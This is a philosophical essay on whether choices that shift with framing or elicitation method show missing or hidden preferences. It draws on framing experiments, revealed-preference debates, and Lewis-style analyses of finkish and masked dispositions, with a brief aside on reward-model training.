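# Preferences as dispositions: whether choices that change with the framing show a missing preference or a hidden one

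## Why a choice that changes with the wording raises a question about preference

A preference is a standing attitude that favours one option over another, such as tea over coffee, a fixed salary over a commission, or one vaccination programme over its rival. "Standing" means that the person has it between choices as well as during them. Philosophers dispute what exactly such an attitude is, but nearly everyone who studies preferences does so by asking people, a procedure called elicitation. A researcher can have people choose between two options, rate each on a scale, or name the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

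Anyone who asks a person to choose has to present the options in some way. A frame is a way of presenting options that leaves their stated outcomes unchanged. For example, a surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 70% chance of survival or a 30% chance of death. In *Framing*, Grüne-Yanoff (2016) distinguishes a narrow sense of the word, which concerns the description and structure of one specific decision problem, from a wide sense that includes any way of marking off a problem or placing it in a context.

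Theories of rational choice usually assume that a person's preferences don't depend on how the options are described or how the preferences are elicited. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) set out two requirements. Description invariance requires a person to make the same choice under equivalent descriptions of the options. Procedure invariance requires a person to rank the options in the same order however a researcher elicits the ranking, so someone who would choose X over Y must also put a higher price on X. A theorist who models people as maximising a single quantity, called utility, needs both requirements, because no single quantity could reproduce an order that shifted with the wording or the method of asking. Classic experiments have found people violating each requirement.

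### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that under programme A, "200 people will be saved", while under programme B there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option.

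Another group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under C, 400 people will die. Under D, there is a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that 600 will. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, C, and 78% chose the gamble, D. If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so C and D are the same options as A and B, worded differently.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. On this account people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 is then worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the sure programme. But losing 400 is also more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble. The word "saved" puts the reference point at everybody dead and the word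 "die" puts it at everybody alive, and the choice follows. (The theory also has people misweight probabilities, which pushes the same way.)

Nobody in this experiment saw both versions, so no one was observed changing an answer. But if the two groups were alike and each student had a fixed answer to each wording, then at least half of them (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die". We can't tell from the percentages which students these were. If students answered partly at random, this minimum no longer holds, and every one of them might have had only a tendency to choose one programme, which the wording shifted.

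A more difficult objection is that the two descriptions may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200, and could likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Someone who read the options that way faced two different problems and could answer them differently without being inconsistent. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much of the effect depends on such omissions, using 1,697 American adults who each made four choices. With the usual incomplete wording, people picked the risky option 23.8% of the time in the version about gains and 47.5% in the version about losses. When the descriptions of both options included the good and bad outcomes, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Complete descriptions therefore removed more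 than half of the difference, leaving about ten percentage points. Earlier and much smaller studies had typically found that complete descriptions eliminated the effect.

The original effect was also larger than later work suggests. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a joint replication by 36 teams found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size. Gaines also asked 1,000 Americans about coronavirus policy in 2020 and found a gap of only about five points, which was not statistically significant, although most other replications from that year did find the effect. The effect is real but moderate, and many people give the same answer with either wording.

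### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Ten years before the disease problem, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, changed how they elicited preferences but kept the wording the same. They built pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

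In the main experiment, 173 male undergraduates first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Lichtenstein and Slovic report results for six pairs. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73%) later priced the long shot higher.

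The students apparently cared which bet they chose. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), with an average of 2.94, and the ratings were as high when a student reversed as when he was consistent. Carelessness also explains the reversals poorly. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if each person had one true preference and sometimes misreported it by accident, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Under the version of this model that best fits the data, reversals in the two directions would be equally common. In fact, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of responses, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

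The arithmetic still allows for a mistake that always goes in the same direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for the odds, but not by enough. That inflates the price of a long shot but barely changes the price of a near-certain win. People who choose between bets don't start from that amount, and they attend more to the probabilities.

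Fourteen students went through a slower version with real money. They made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed on some pairs, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six gave in after a little persuasion, and three more gave in only after he described a "money pump", a series of trades that are each fair by the student's own answers but together take away the student's points without the student ever playing a bet. The other two refused to change and said their answers reflected how they really felt.

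Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversal and mostly failed, but it is not universal. In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) gave 325 people three pairs of bets each and let them say the bets in a pair were equally good. The standard reversal occurred in 17% of pairs, and two-thirds of the participants never showed it.

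### From a changed answer to a missing preference

After 25 years of experiments on how choices change with the wording, Paul Slovic reached a conclusion that has shaped the field since. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that in many decisions people construct their preferences when asked, rather than consulting a ranking they already have. They use whatever method the question suggests, such as starting from a salient number and adjusting it, going by the most important attribute, or ignoring what the options share. A different question suggests a different method, which produces a different ranking. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist at all if they are constructed this way.

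Slovic borrows an old joke about three baseball umpires from an article by Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Applied to preferences, the joke gives three positions. People may have preferences much as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. They may know their preferences outright, as they know the multiplication table. Or they may have no preference to report until someone asks. Slovic thinks the experiments fit the last position best. He restricts the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, houses and surgical treatments, so it doesn't cover a choice between tea and coffee.

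There is good evidence that people work out their answers as they are being asked, and that the method of asking affects how they do so. In an experiment that Slovic describes, Schkade and Johnson tracked what people looked at on a screen. People whose answers reversed between choosing and pricing spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. This evidence does not justify inferring from a changed answer that the person had no preference between the options beforehand, because someone with a preference can still work out an answer that gets it wrong.

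Tversky and Kahneman compare the effects of framing to changes in the apparent height of mountains. A traveller who sees two peaks trade places in apparent height as the road turns will decide that some of his impressions were mistaken, but he will still believe that each mountain has a height. The comparison suggests that a true preference may likewise lie behind answers that shift with the wording. But mountains can be surveyed, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that decisions lack any such objective standard. Someone who says that there is a true preference behind the shifting answers therefore has to explain what it would mean for that preference to exist.

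### The glass that never breaks

On one account, a preference is a disposition, which is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. The usual example is a fragile glass, which would break if struck. The blow is the trigger and the breaking is the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) says that nothing an object actually does seems to be necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A glass can sit in a cupboard for a century without breaking and still be fragile the whole time.

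Philosophers have also described cases in which the trigger occurs but the response, or its absence, is a misleading sign of whether the object has the disposition. A mask blocks the response, as packing does when it keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A fink removes or creates the disposition at the moment the trigger occurs. A mimic produces the response without the disposition.

If preferences are dispositions, a person can prefer one programme to another without ever having thought about either, and can have that preference while giving an answer that conflicts with it. A firm answer might also come from something other than a preference. A changed answer therefore does not prove that a preference is missing, because a preference need not show in every answer. However, anyone can defend a claim about any preference by saying that it was there and something hid it, and this explains nothing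 unless there is a way to check.

### Three readings of a changed answer

Suppose a student chooses the safe bet and then puts a higher price on the long shot. On one reading, she had no preference between them before the experiment, and choosing and pricing led her to form different ones. (Having no preference is not the same as indifference, which is a settled view that the two are equally good.) This reading is most plausible where people have had little occasion to form a view. Few people, for example, have already ranked cleaner air against a better computer. When a study cited by Slovic asked people to compare the two, 41% chose the air but put the higher price on the computer.

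Another reading is that she had a preference, but the frame or the procedure hid it. Some cases look very much like this. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices, one between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25% chance of gaining 1,000, and the other between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 1,000. The most common combination was the sure gain with the risky loss, which 73% chose, while only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. When the payoffs are added up, the popular combination has the same odds as the reverse but leaves people 10 dollars worse off whether they win or lose. When 86 other people saw the combinations already added up, all of them took the better one. It would be strange to say that the 73% had no preference for more money over less, since it was the presentation that kept them from seeing where that preference applied.

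The disease problem has no such clear resolution. Tversky and Kahneman say it is not obvious which of the two answers a person should give up. For the bets, Slovic reports a later analysis in which overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the stated price is higher than the sum the person would accept in a direct choice, so the finding does not establish that the person had a hidden preference for the safe bet and gave a faulty price. Slovic warns against treating the choice as the true preference on these grounds.

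The remaining reading is that her preferences are context-relative, meaning that they are stable within one kind of context but different in another. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who chose the safe bet over the long shot three times out of three. He priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safe bet at 400 points every time. He does not seem to have been making up his answers afresh, since he was steady within each procedure and differed only between them. Another student explained that a bet was worth something different to him once he was no longer comparing it with anything. It is debatable whether playing a bet and selling it are different enough to justify two preferences. It is harder still to see how "saved" and "die" could be, when the same people live and die under both wordings.

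The choice of reading matters to anyone who trains a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. Developers then train the system to score well. If the people judging favour a different output when the layout or the rating method changes, the developer must decide whether one of the answers is an error to correct for, whether each is right in its own context, or whether there was no preference for the model to predict. López-Pérez and Spiegelman describe the same problem for anyone who allocates resources by other people's stated preferences. They write that it would help to know which procedure comes closest to the true preferences, "assuming such preferences exist at all".

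## Saying what a preference is a disposition to do

Anyone who claims that the wording of a question hid a person's preference has to say what that person is disposed to do, and in what circumstances. In *Preferences*, Guala (2019) uses a working definition: a system A has a disposition if it has causal properties such that A does B when circumstances C occur. Salt (A), for example, dissolves (B) when someone puts it in water (C). Guala leaves aside the dispute over whether an if-then sentence can fully capture a disposition. For a preference, A is usually a person and B is usually a choice, and most of the difficulty is in specifying the circumstances C.

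### Why the circumstances include beliefs

Guala imagines two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he prefers it to its rival, Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences, so nobody could learn either man's preference just by watching where he eats. An observer who knew what each man believed could infer his preference, but inferring a belief from a choice requires already knowing the preference.

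Guala therefore calls preferences "belief-dependent dispositions", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Tony is disposed to go to Vesuvio when he believes that both restaurants are open. He still has this disposition while he eats at Bella Napoli. It doesn't show because its trigger, which includes the belief that Vesuvio is open, hasn't occurred.

Guala writes the whole account as a formula:

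C [+ causal basis] → B

The causal basis is whatever in the person produces the response when the trigger occurs. The brackets mean we can state the disposition without knowing its basis. Suppose Tony got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and has since refused pepperoni three times. The first time, he had a gut feeling of disgust. The second time, he felt nothing but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking about it. Guala says Tony had one preference throughout, with three different causal bases.

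On Guala's account, Slovic's evidence that people choose and price bets by different methods doesn't by itself show a difference in preference, because Tony's method changed twice while his preference stayed the same. The evidence against a single preference is that the different methods lead to conflicting answers.

Leaving out the causal basis has a cost. Guala recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. "She chose the sure programme because she was disposed to" would be just as empty if it told us nothing else about her. A useful claim about a preference also covers situations that haven't happened. Tony's preference for Vesuvio explains why he usually eats there, and also why he would go elsewhere if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. Guala contrasts this with a cocaine habit that continues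 whatever the drug costs. Such a habit is regular, but a theory of choice can't explain it, because it doesn't respond to costs and benefits. (He adds that real addictions are rarely that rigid.)

The basis also matters to anyone who wants to change the answers. Guala describes a buyer who compares cars two at a time and picks whichever wins on more of three attributes: comfort, speed and price. With some sets of three cars, she prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A hiring committee of three can produce the same cycle if it votes on three candidates in pairs, even though each member ranks them consistently. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut. Guala points out that reframing the options wouldn't fix the committee's cycle, which comes from its voting rule, so the committee needs a different rule.

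### Whether a preference is anything more than choices

Some economists would drop the causal basis and say that preferences are just patterns of choice. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes three things called "revealed preference theory". The first is a research programme that the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938 and that developed tools for working out utility functions from people's choices. The second is the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices. The third, which Beck attacks, is the claim that "she prefers X to Y" only means that she would choose X in some circumstances where Y was available.

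The two pizzerias illustrate one of his arguments, the argument from belief. Beck adds an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who concluded that Sam prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful would predict her later choices badly. The other argument is that economists cite preferences as causes of choices. If my preference for the vegetarian dish is my choosing it, then explaining the choice by the preference is circular.

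A defender of the theory can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances, so preferring falafel to kebab means choosing the falafel in circumstances that include believing it is falafel. Beck and Guala object that this brings back the unobservable psychology that the theory was meant to remove. I think they are right that this conflicts with the theory's motive, but the reply gets the form of the claim right, since it includes beliefs in C, as Guala does.

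Beck gives a more damaging reply to another defence, in which some philosophers suggest that choices can explain other choices, so that nothing has to lie behind them. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a coin flip that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. Then suppose someone pushes her hand towards the tea and changes nothing else about her. If her first choice caused the second, she should now choose the coin flip that might win her tea. Much more plausibly, she would still choose the one that might win her coffee, because both choices come from the same source. So the preference is better identified with that source than with either choice.

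Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, go further and defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states. They argue that the best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, and that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to, even unobservable things such as electrons. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept preferences too, unless they have special reasons to doubt the theories. This is a fair argument that preferences exist in general, but it does not establish that a particular student had a preference between two disease programmes before reading about them.

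For framing, Dietrich and List's more useful point is that evidence can fail to settle a question in two ways. Either there is a fact that the evidence doesn't establish, or there is no fact. In their example, from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest takes the medium apple from a bowl holding a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large apple is gone. No ranking of the apples by size fits both choices. They could be explained by a rule of politeness, a desire for approval, or a complicated preference about taking this apple from that bowl. Dietrich and List think that one of these explanations can still be correct, and that other evidence, such as what the guest says about his reasons, can help identify it. A hidden preference would likewise be a fact that further evidence could help identify, whereas if the preference is missing, there is no such fact.

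Must the source of the choices be mental? Dietrich and List are functionalists, who hold that something is a preference because of its role in directing action, whatever it is made of. Guala accepts most of this but doubts that "mental" is a useful word for it. Economists attribute preferences to households and committees, and biologists attribute them to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when given an electric shock. No single psychology covers all of these. Hausman, a mentalist, grants this and limits his view to human preferences.

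Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, gives a worked example of how much a functionalist might include. Eve gets a utility of 100 from hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 from hearing a Beyoncé song. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A gamble that gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise has an expected utility of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 85. Eve should therefore rank Aerosmith for certain highest, followed by the first gamble, the reverse gamble, and Beyoncé for certain.

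A purely behavioural claim covers only what Eve would pick from each menu. A functionalist can add that Eve would smile on hearing Aerosmith, that she would be disappointed if she took the worse gamble and missed the song, and that her estimate would change if someone she trusted told her how many diamonds were in the deck. Clarke sees a dilemma here. If anything can count as an inner state, the functionalist's claim becomes a long list of inputs and outputs, which the behavioural economist could accept. If only some things count, the functionalist has to make risky claims about the brain. Either way, the example shows that a choice is only one of the responses that might reveal a preference.

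### How finely to describe the options

Hausman holds that a preference, as economists use the term, is a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and subjective because it concerns the options as the person understands them. It is total because it covers everything that matters to her in the choice. Liking the taste of coffee more than that of tea is only a partial evaluation, since she may also care about cost or sleep. A total evaluation needn't be careful and could rest on a whim.

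Thoma doubts that people have many evaluations of this kind. In an example that Beck discusses, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste better, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. "She prefers coffee to tea" doesn't fit her choice on the second day. To give her one consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options more finely, as coffee on an ordinary day, tea before an important meeting, and so on. But on the ordinary day she just liked coffee, and probably didn't think about meetings. Thoma concludes that the finely described preferences that fit her choices aren't states of her mind.

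Hausman replies that the consistency requirements are idealisations, and that a rough description will do whenever the details it omits make no difference to the choices under study. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees that this is often reasonable. But she objects that the level of detail at which an economist can fit a person's choices with stable preferences need not match the level at which the person has attitudes. She recommends choosing the description only for how well it captures the choices, and then asking which mental states best explain the pattern. She expects these to be mostly partial evaluations of coarser things, such as a liking for the taste of coffee.

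Beck answers that the preference could be the whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on one day and tea on the other. Parts of it are present but inactive on an ordinary day. Suppose an economist observes her only on days without meetings and concludes that coffee always has a higher utility for her than tea. This accurately summarizes what she did, but it is false as a description of her because it implies that she would also drink coffee before a meeting. Two people can therefore agree about every choice she has made and still disagree about what she prefers. This seems to me the best reason for treating preferences as dispositions, since a list of past choices leaves out any preference whose trigger never occurred.

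The analyst still has to decide which details belong in the description of an option. Beck reports two conditions proposed by Thoma. The description must be consistent with what the person believes about her options. It must also include any feature she perceives if believing it was absent would change her choice in some situation. Thoma hopes these conditions let economists describe options without knowing what motivates people. Beck objects that the obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that her preferences respond to it, in which case the second condition implicitly uses information about her preferences.

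Framing effects are a problem for both of them. Suppose a student would choose the sure programme when the outcomes are described with "saved" and the gamble when they are described with "die". She perceives the wording and it affects her choice, so Thoma's second condition seems to make it part of the programmes' descriptions. The student then has a consistent ranking of four options, and no change of wording could show her to be inconsistent. That ranking is adequate for predicting her answers, but she may care only about who lives and dies, not about the wording. If so, a feature can change a person's choice without being something her preferences respond to, and Beck's obvious explanation fails in this case. Anyone who wants to know whether she prefers one *programme* to the other has to leave the wording out of the options and give a reason for doing so.

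### Preferences for things nobody has met

If a preference can exist before its trigger occurs, it might also exist before the person has come across the things she prefers. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, defends a view of this kind. He accepts that context affects choices, but argues that much of the evidence for constructed preferences shows only that people find it hard to judge how good a feature is in absolute terms, or to trade it off against another. They therefore rely on whatever comparison is in front of them. He thinks they also have "inherent preferences", which context does not determine. People are receptive or unreceptive to certain features and combinations of features, "including those that may not yet exist". These preferences have the most influence when someone experiences a thing directly, for example by sleeping on a new pillow, and has few comparisons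 available.

In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) are sympathetic to Simonson but propose that the stable dispositions are towards broad qualities, such as comfort, speed or pleasure. They call these qualities meta-attributes, and suggest that people build preferences for particular products from their dispositions towards them. Before the Nintendo Wii appeared, nobody had a preference for its motion-sensitive remote, but some people may already have had a disposition towards lifelike games. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet food, which shows up as a preference for chocolate over broccoli once she has tasted both.

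On this proposal, a person can construct a preference on the spot and still draw on something already there. Kivetz and colleagues point out that some of the best-known context effects depend on this. If an experimenter adds a decoy that is clearly worse than option X but not clearly worse than option Y, more people choose X. The decoy can have this effect only on people who already want more of whatever it lacks.

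They also discuss an equation from Tversky and Simonson that combines the stable part with the part that depends on context:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S)

Here V is the value that a person's choice reflects when she considers option x in the set of options S, v(x) is the value of x apart from the context, g(x, S) is what the context adds or takes away, and θ is the weight of the context. She chooses x over y when v(x) − v(y) + θ[g(x, S) − g(y, S)] is greater than zero. Suppose v(x) is greater than v(y) by 2. If the context gives y an advantage of 3, she will choose y, although she has a standing disposition in favour of x. If instead v(x) and v(y) are equal, and she always meets the two options in the same context, which favours x, she will choose x every time.

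Steady answers can therefore come entirely from the context. Kivetz and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a seemingly stable preference may be one that people rebuild in the same way whenever the context recurs. They admit it is currently difficult to test whether a stable disposition or the context drove a particular choice. They also warn that an equation of this type can fit people's choices well without describing how people make them. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that v(x) corresponds to anything in the person.

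In *Preference construction and preference stability*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) reject Simonson's way of putting the question. They argue that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences, and that researchers should study which conditions make preferences stable rather than look for "inherent" ones, a notion they find unclear. They also note that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as what they predict they will like. This weakens Simonson's suggestion that inherent preferences have the most influence during experience, because the pleasure someone takes in a pillow may also depend partly on context.

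The charge of unclarity seems fair. Kivetz and colleagues quote Simonson's definition of inherent preferences as stable components or dispositions that "reside within a person over an extended period". This definition covers where the preferences are and how long they last, but not what would bring them out or what the person would then do. The example of the child is clearer because it includes both: she tastes chocolate and broccoli, and then takes one of them. We can use it to make a prediction about a child who has tasted neither, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

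### Four things to write down

A claim about a preference is therefore incomplete until the analyst has specified the trigger, the manifestation, which beliefs to hold fixed, and how finely to describe the options. Each can change the conclusion, even in an ordinary case.

Suppose Ana's canteen serves a curry and a salad every day. At the counter, she takes the curry on cool days and the salad on hot ones, but she always ticks the salad when she orders on a form the evening before. She says the salad is the better lunch for her, but she enjoys the curry more. She is a vegetarian and believes the curry is vegetarian, but the cook puts fish sauce in it. If she knew this, she would never take it.

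On cool days, the preference we attribute to her depends on which trigger we choose. She prefers the curry if the trigger is standing at the counter, and the salad if it is being given the form. If we include both triggers, she has either two preferences tied to different contexts or one preference that the counter or the form hides, and her two responses alone don't show which.

The choice of manifestation matters even if the analyst considers only the situation at the counter. Ana picks the curry and enjoys it more, but she judges the salad to be better. An economist who studies purchases will probably count what she picks. A mentalist like Hausman would also start from what she picks, given her beliefs, but would treat it as evidence of an overall evaluation. Her remark that the salad is better for her doesn't contradict that evaluation if she was talking only about her health, but the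 analyst would have to ask her what she meant.

She takes the curry on a cool day, but if she knew it had fish sauce in it, she would take the salad, without any change in her tastes or principles. Like Sam with the wasabi, she has shown a preference for the dish she thinks she is getting, and it would be a mistake to report this as a preference for a curry with fish sauce in it.

Finally, the options can be described in more or less detail. If they are just "curry" and "salad", she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, and seems to have no stable preference. If they are "curry on a cool day" and "salad on a cool day", her preference is steady. An analyst who visited only in winter wouldn't notice the difference, and would wrongly predict that she takes the curry in July. But an analyst could also keep adding details, such as the name on the menu or the position of the dishes on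 the counter, until every lunch was a different pair of options and no two choices could conflict.

With all four settled, the claim might be that on a cool day, at the counter, believing that the curry is vegetarian, Ana would take the curry over the salad. Someone could check that claim, and it is compatible with another true claim, that on the same day at the same counter she would take the salad if she knew about the fish sauce. Two people who argue over whether Ana really prefers the curry may agree on both claims and disagree only about which one "prefers" should refer to.

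## How a disposition can be present without showing

The claim about Ana and the curry was an if-then sentence. The view that a sentence of this form can fully capture a disposition is the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.

On a simple analysis, a glass is disposed to break (the manifestation) when struck (the trigger) if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Similarly, a person prefers A to B if and only if she would choose A if she had to choose between them. Lewis (1997) recalls in *Finkish Dispositions* that philosophers all used to think something like this, but he calls it "Simple indeed – but false." The counterexamples involve a machine, packing material and a man who hates styrofoam. Each has a counterpart among choices, and these counterparts support different interpretations of an answer that changes with the framing.

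### Wires, packed glasses and styrofoam

The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which senses when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live. Because current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, the wire is disposed to conduct according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead. Martin also imagined the reverse case, in which a live wire would not conduct when touched because the machine would instantly make it dead. Lewis points out that the reverse machine could be an ordinary fast circuit-breaker, provided that the response takes time, such as a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone.

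Choosing takes time too. Suppose a tourist has given no thought to the two museums in town, and a friend asks whether she would rather see the modern one or the old masters. As she considers the question, she warms to the modern one and says so. The question worked like the electro-fink, by creating the preference she then expressed. This is roughly what Slovic means by constructing a preference, but the simple analysis rules this out. It implies that she already preferred the modern one, because she would have said so if asked, and that anyone who would give a definite answer to such a question already has a preference. If a different description would have led her to choose the old masters, that supports the view that she had no preference beforehand.

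The reverse machine is like the case of a teenager who would rather go swimming than to the cinema, until his father asks him to choose and the thought of swimming with his father puts him off. He did prefer swimming, but he had lost that preference by the time he answered "the cinema", so it wasn't hidden.

Mark Johnston's example of a mask is packing material inside a fragile glass, and Alexander Bird's is an antidote that someone takes after swallowing a poison. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, distinguishes two kinds of mask. Some stop a response after it has begun, as an antidote does when the poison is damaging the organs. Others, such as bubble wrap, keep the response from starting. Masks are common, as in the example Kroll quotes from Michael Fara, who is disposed to go to sleep when he is tired, but sometimes noise in the street keeps him awake.

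In one example of a masked preference, a saver wants the cheaper of two otherwise identical funds. One brochure gives the fee as an annual percentage and the other as a monthly sum. He reads both figures, doesn't convert them, and picks the more expensive fund because its brochure looks more solid. He would pick the cheaper one if both fees were in the same units. This change supports the view that his preference was hidden rather than missing. He resembles the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment who chose a worse pair of bets when nobody had added up the payoffs for them. If he had falsely believed that the more expensive fund was cheaper, his preference would have been untriggered, like Tony's for Pizza Vesuvio, rather than masked.

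Lewis credits Daniel Nolan with the story of the Hater of Styrofoam. When someone strikes a styrofoam dish, it makes a distinctive sound, and the Hater hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, but most people wouldn't call it fragile. Likewise, a diner may have no preference between two wines but order the Rioja every time because a waiter who earns a commission on it recommends it whenever he hesitates over the list. If the diner comes on another waiter's night and orders the Merlot, the change supports the view that he had no preference, and his earlier consistency was poor evidence that he had one.

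Lewis thinks the styrofoam case turns on the meaning of "fragile" and has no bearing on dispositions in general. "Fragile" may imply that a thing breaks by the usual direct process. "Lethal" doesn't imply a direct process, since HIV is a lethal virus even though other infections do the killing. The same question arises for "prefers". Guala allowed Tony's preference to work through disgust, memory or habit, but these were all internal to Tony, whereas the commission is external to the diner.

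### Holding the basis fixed

To repair the analysis, Lewis turns to the causal basis, such as the structure that makes a glass break when struck. Slightly simplified, his proposal is:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred at t and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.

The dead wire no longer counts as disposed to conduct, because it doesn't yet have the property that would let current through. The live wire on the reverse machine does count, because it has that property and would conduct if it kept it. The word "cause" rules out properties that have nothing to do with the response, such as the colour of a glass. Lewis adds that s and B must be the complete cause as far as the thing's own properties are concerned. Otherwise a glass would already count as fragile if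 it had half of what it takes to break and would gain the other half when struck. "Intrinsic" means that the property belongs to the thing itself, whatever its surroundings. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him will regret it because of the disposition of his very big brother, who is neither.

Suppose a student, Leila, chooses the sure programme in the disease problem when she reads that people "will be saved" and the gamble when she reads that people "will die". Whether she had a preference depends on her state before she read either version. Perhaps she already cared most about making sure some people survived, and the word "die" made her lose that concern before she answered. In that case, she was disposed to choose the sure programme until the wording removed the disposition.

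But suppose that prospect theory describes her correctly. She then has a habit of judging outcomes from whichever reference point the wording suggests, and she keeps this habit throughout the questionnaire. The habit and the wording together cause her to choose the sure programme when the outcomes are described with "saved" and the gamble when they are described with "die". On Lewis's analysis, she has had two dispositions all along, each with its own trigger, and neither wording has removed either of them.

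The tourist is also harder to classify than the dead wire. If her liking for the modern museum grew out of tastes she already had, those tastes and the question together caused her answer, so she was disposed to give it before her friend spoke. A preference constructed on the spot can therefore manifest an older disposition, much as Kivetz and colleagues proposed. It doesn't follow that she had the preference earlier, just as a woman who would fall in love with a man at first sight does not love him before they meet.

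Masks are still a problem for the repaired analysis. Packing doesn't change the structure of the glass, so the glass keeps B and still doesn't break. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser proposes instead that we imagine the trigger and B as independent of each other, except that together they produce the response. He argues that this gives the same verdicts on finks, and that a similar condition linking the trigger and the response can deal with masks. Under that condition, we would imagine that a blow affects whether the glass breaks only by acting on its structure, which rules out a sorcerer who coats the glass as the blow falls. It is less clear how to apply this to Leila, because the wording is part of what triggers her choice, and she can't read about the programmes without some wording.

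### Getting specific about the trigger

Lewis has another answer to masks. He suggests that a poison is a substance disposed to cause death "if ingested without its antidote". Taking a poison with its antidote is then no counterexample, because the trigger hasn't occurred. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use this move, known as getting specific, to defend the simple analysis against all the counterexamples at once. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, which it would do, but it is not disposed to break when struck. They also hold that a styrofoam dish near the Hater is disposed to break when struck.

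The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis can't comfortably treat masks this way. He argues against the simple analysis from the premise that two things with the same intrinsic properties have the same dispositions. An identical glass without packing is clearly disposed to break when struck, so by that premise the packed one is too.

In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek distinguishes everyday words like "fragile" from philosophers' formulas like "disposed to break when struck". He uses Lewis's example of a glass whose owner, a sorcerer, would toughen it by magic the moment anyone struck it. Hájek concludes that this glass is fragile but is not disposed to break when struck. If "prefers" works like "fragile", someone could prefer A to B without being disposed to choose A when given the choice, and no formula about what she would choose could define her preference.

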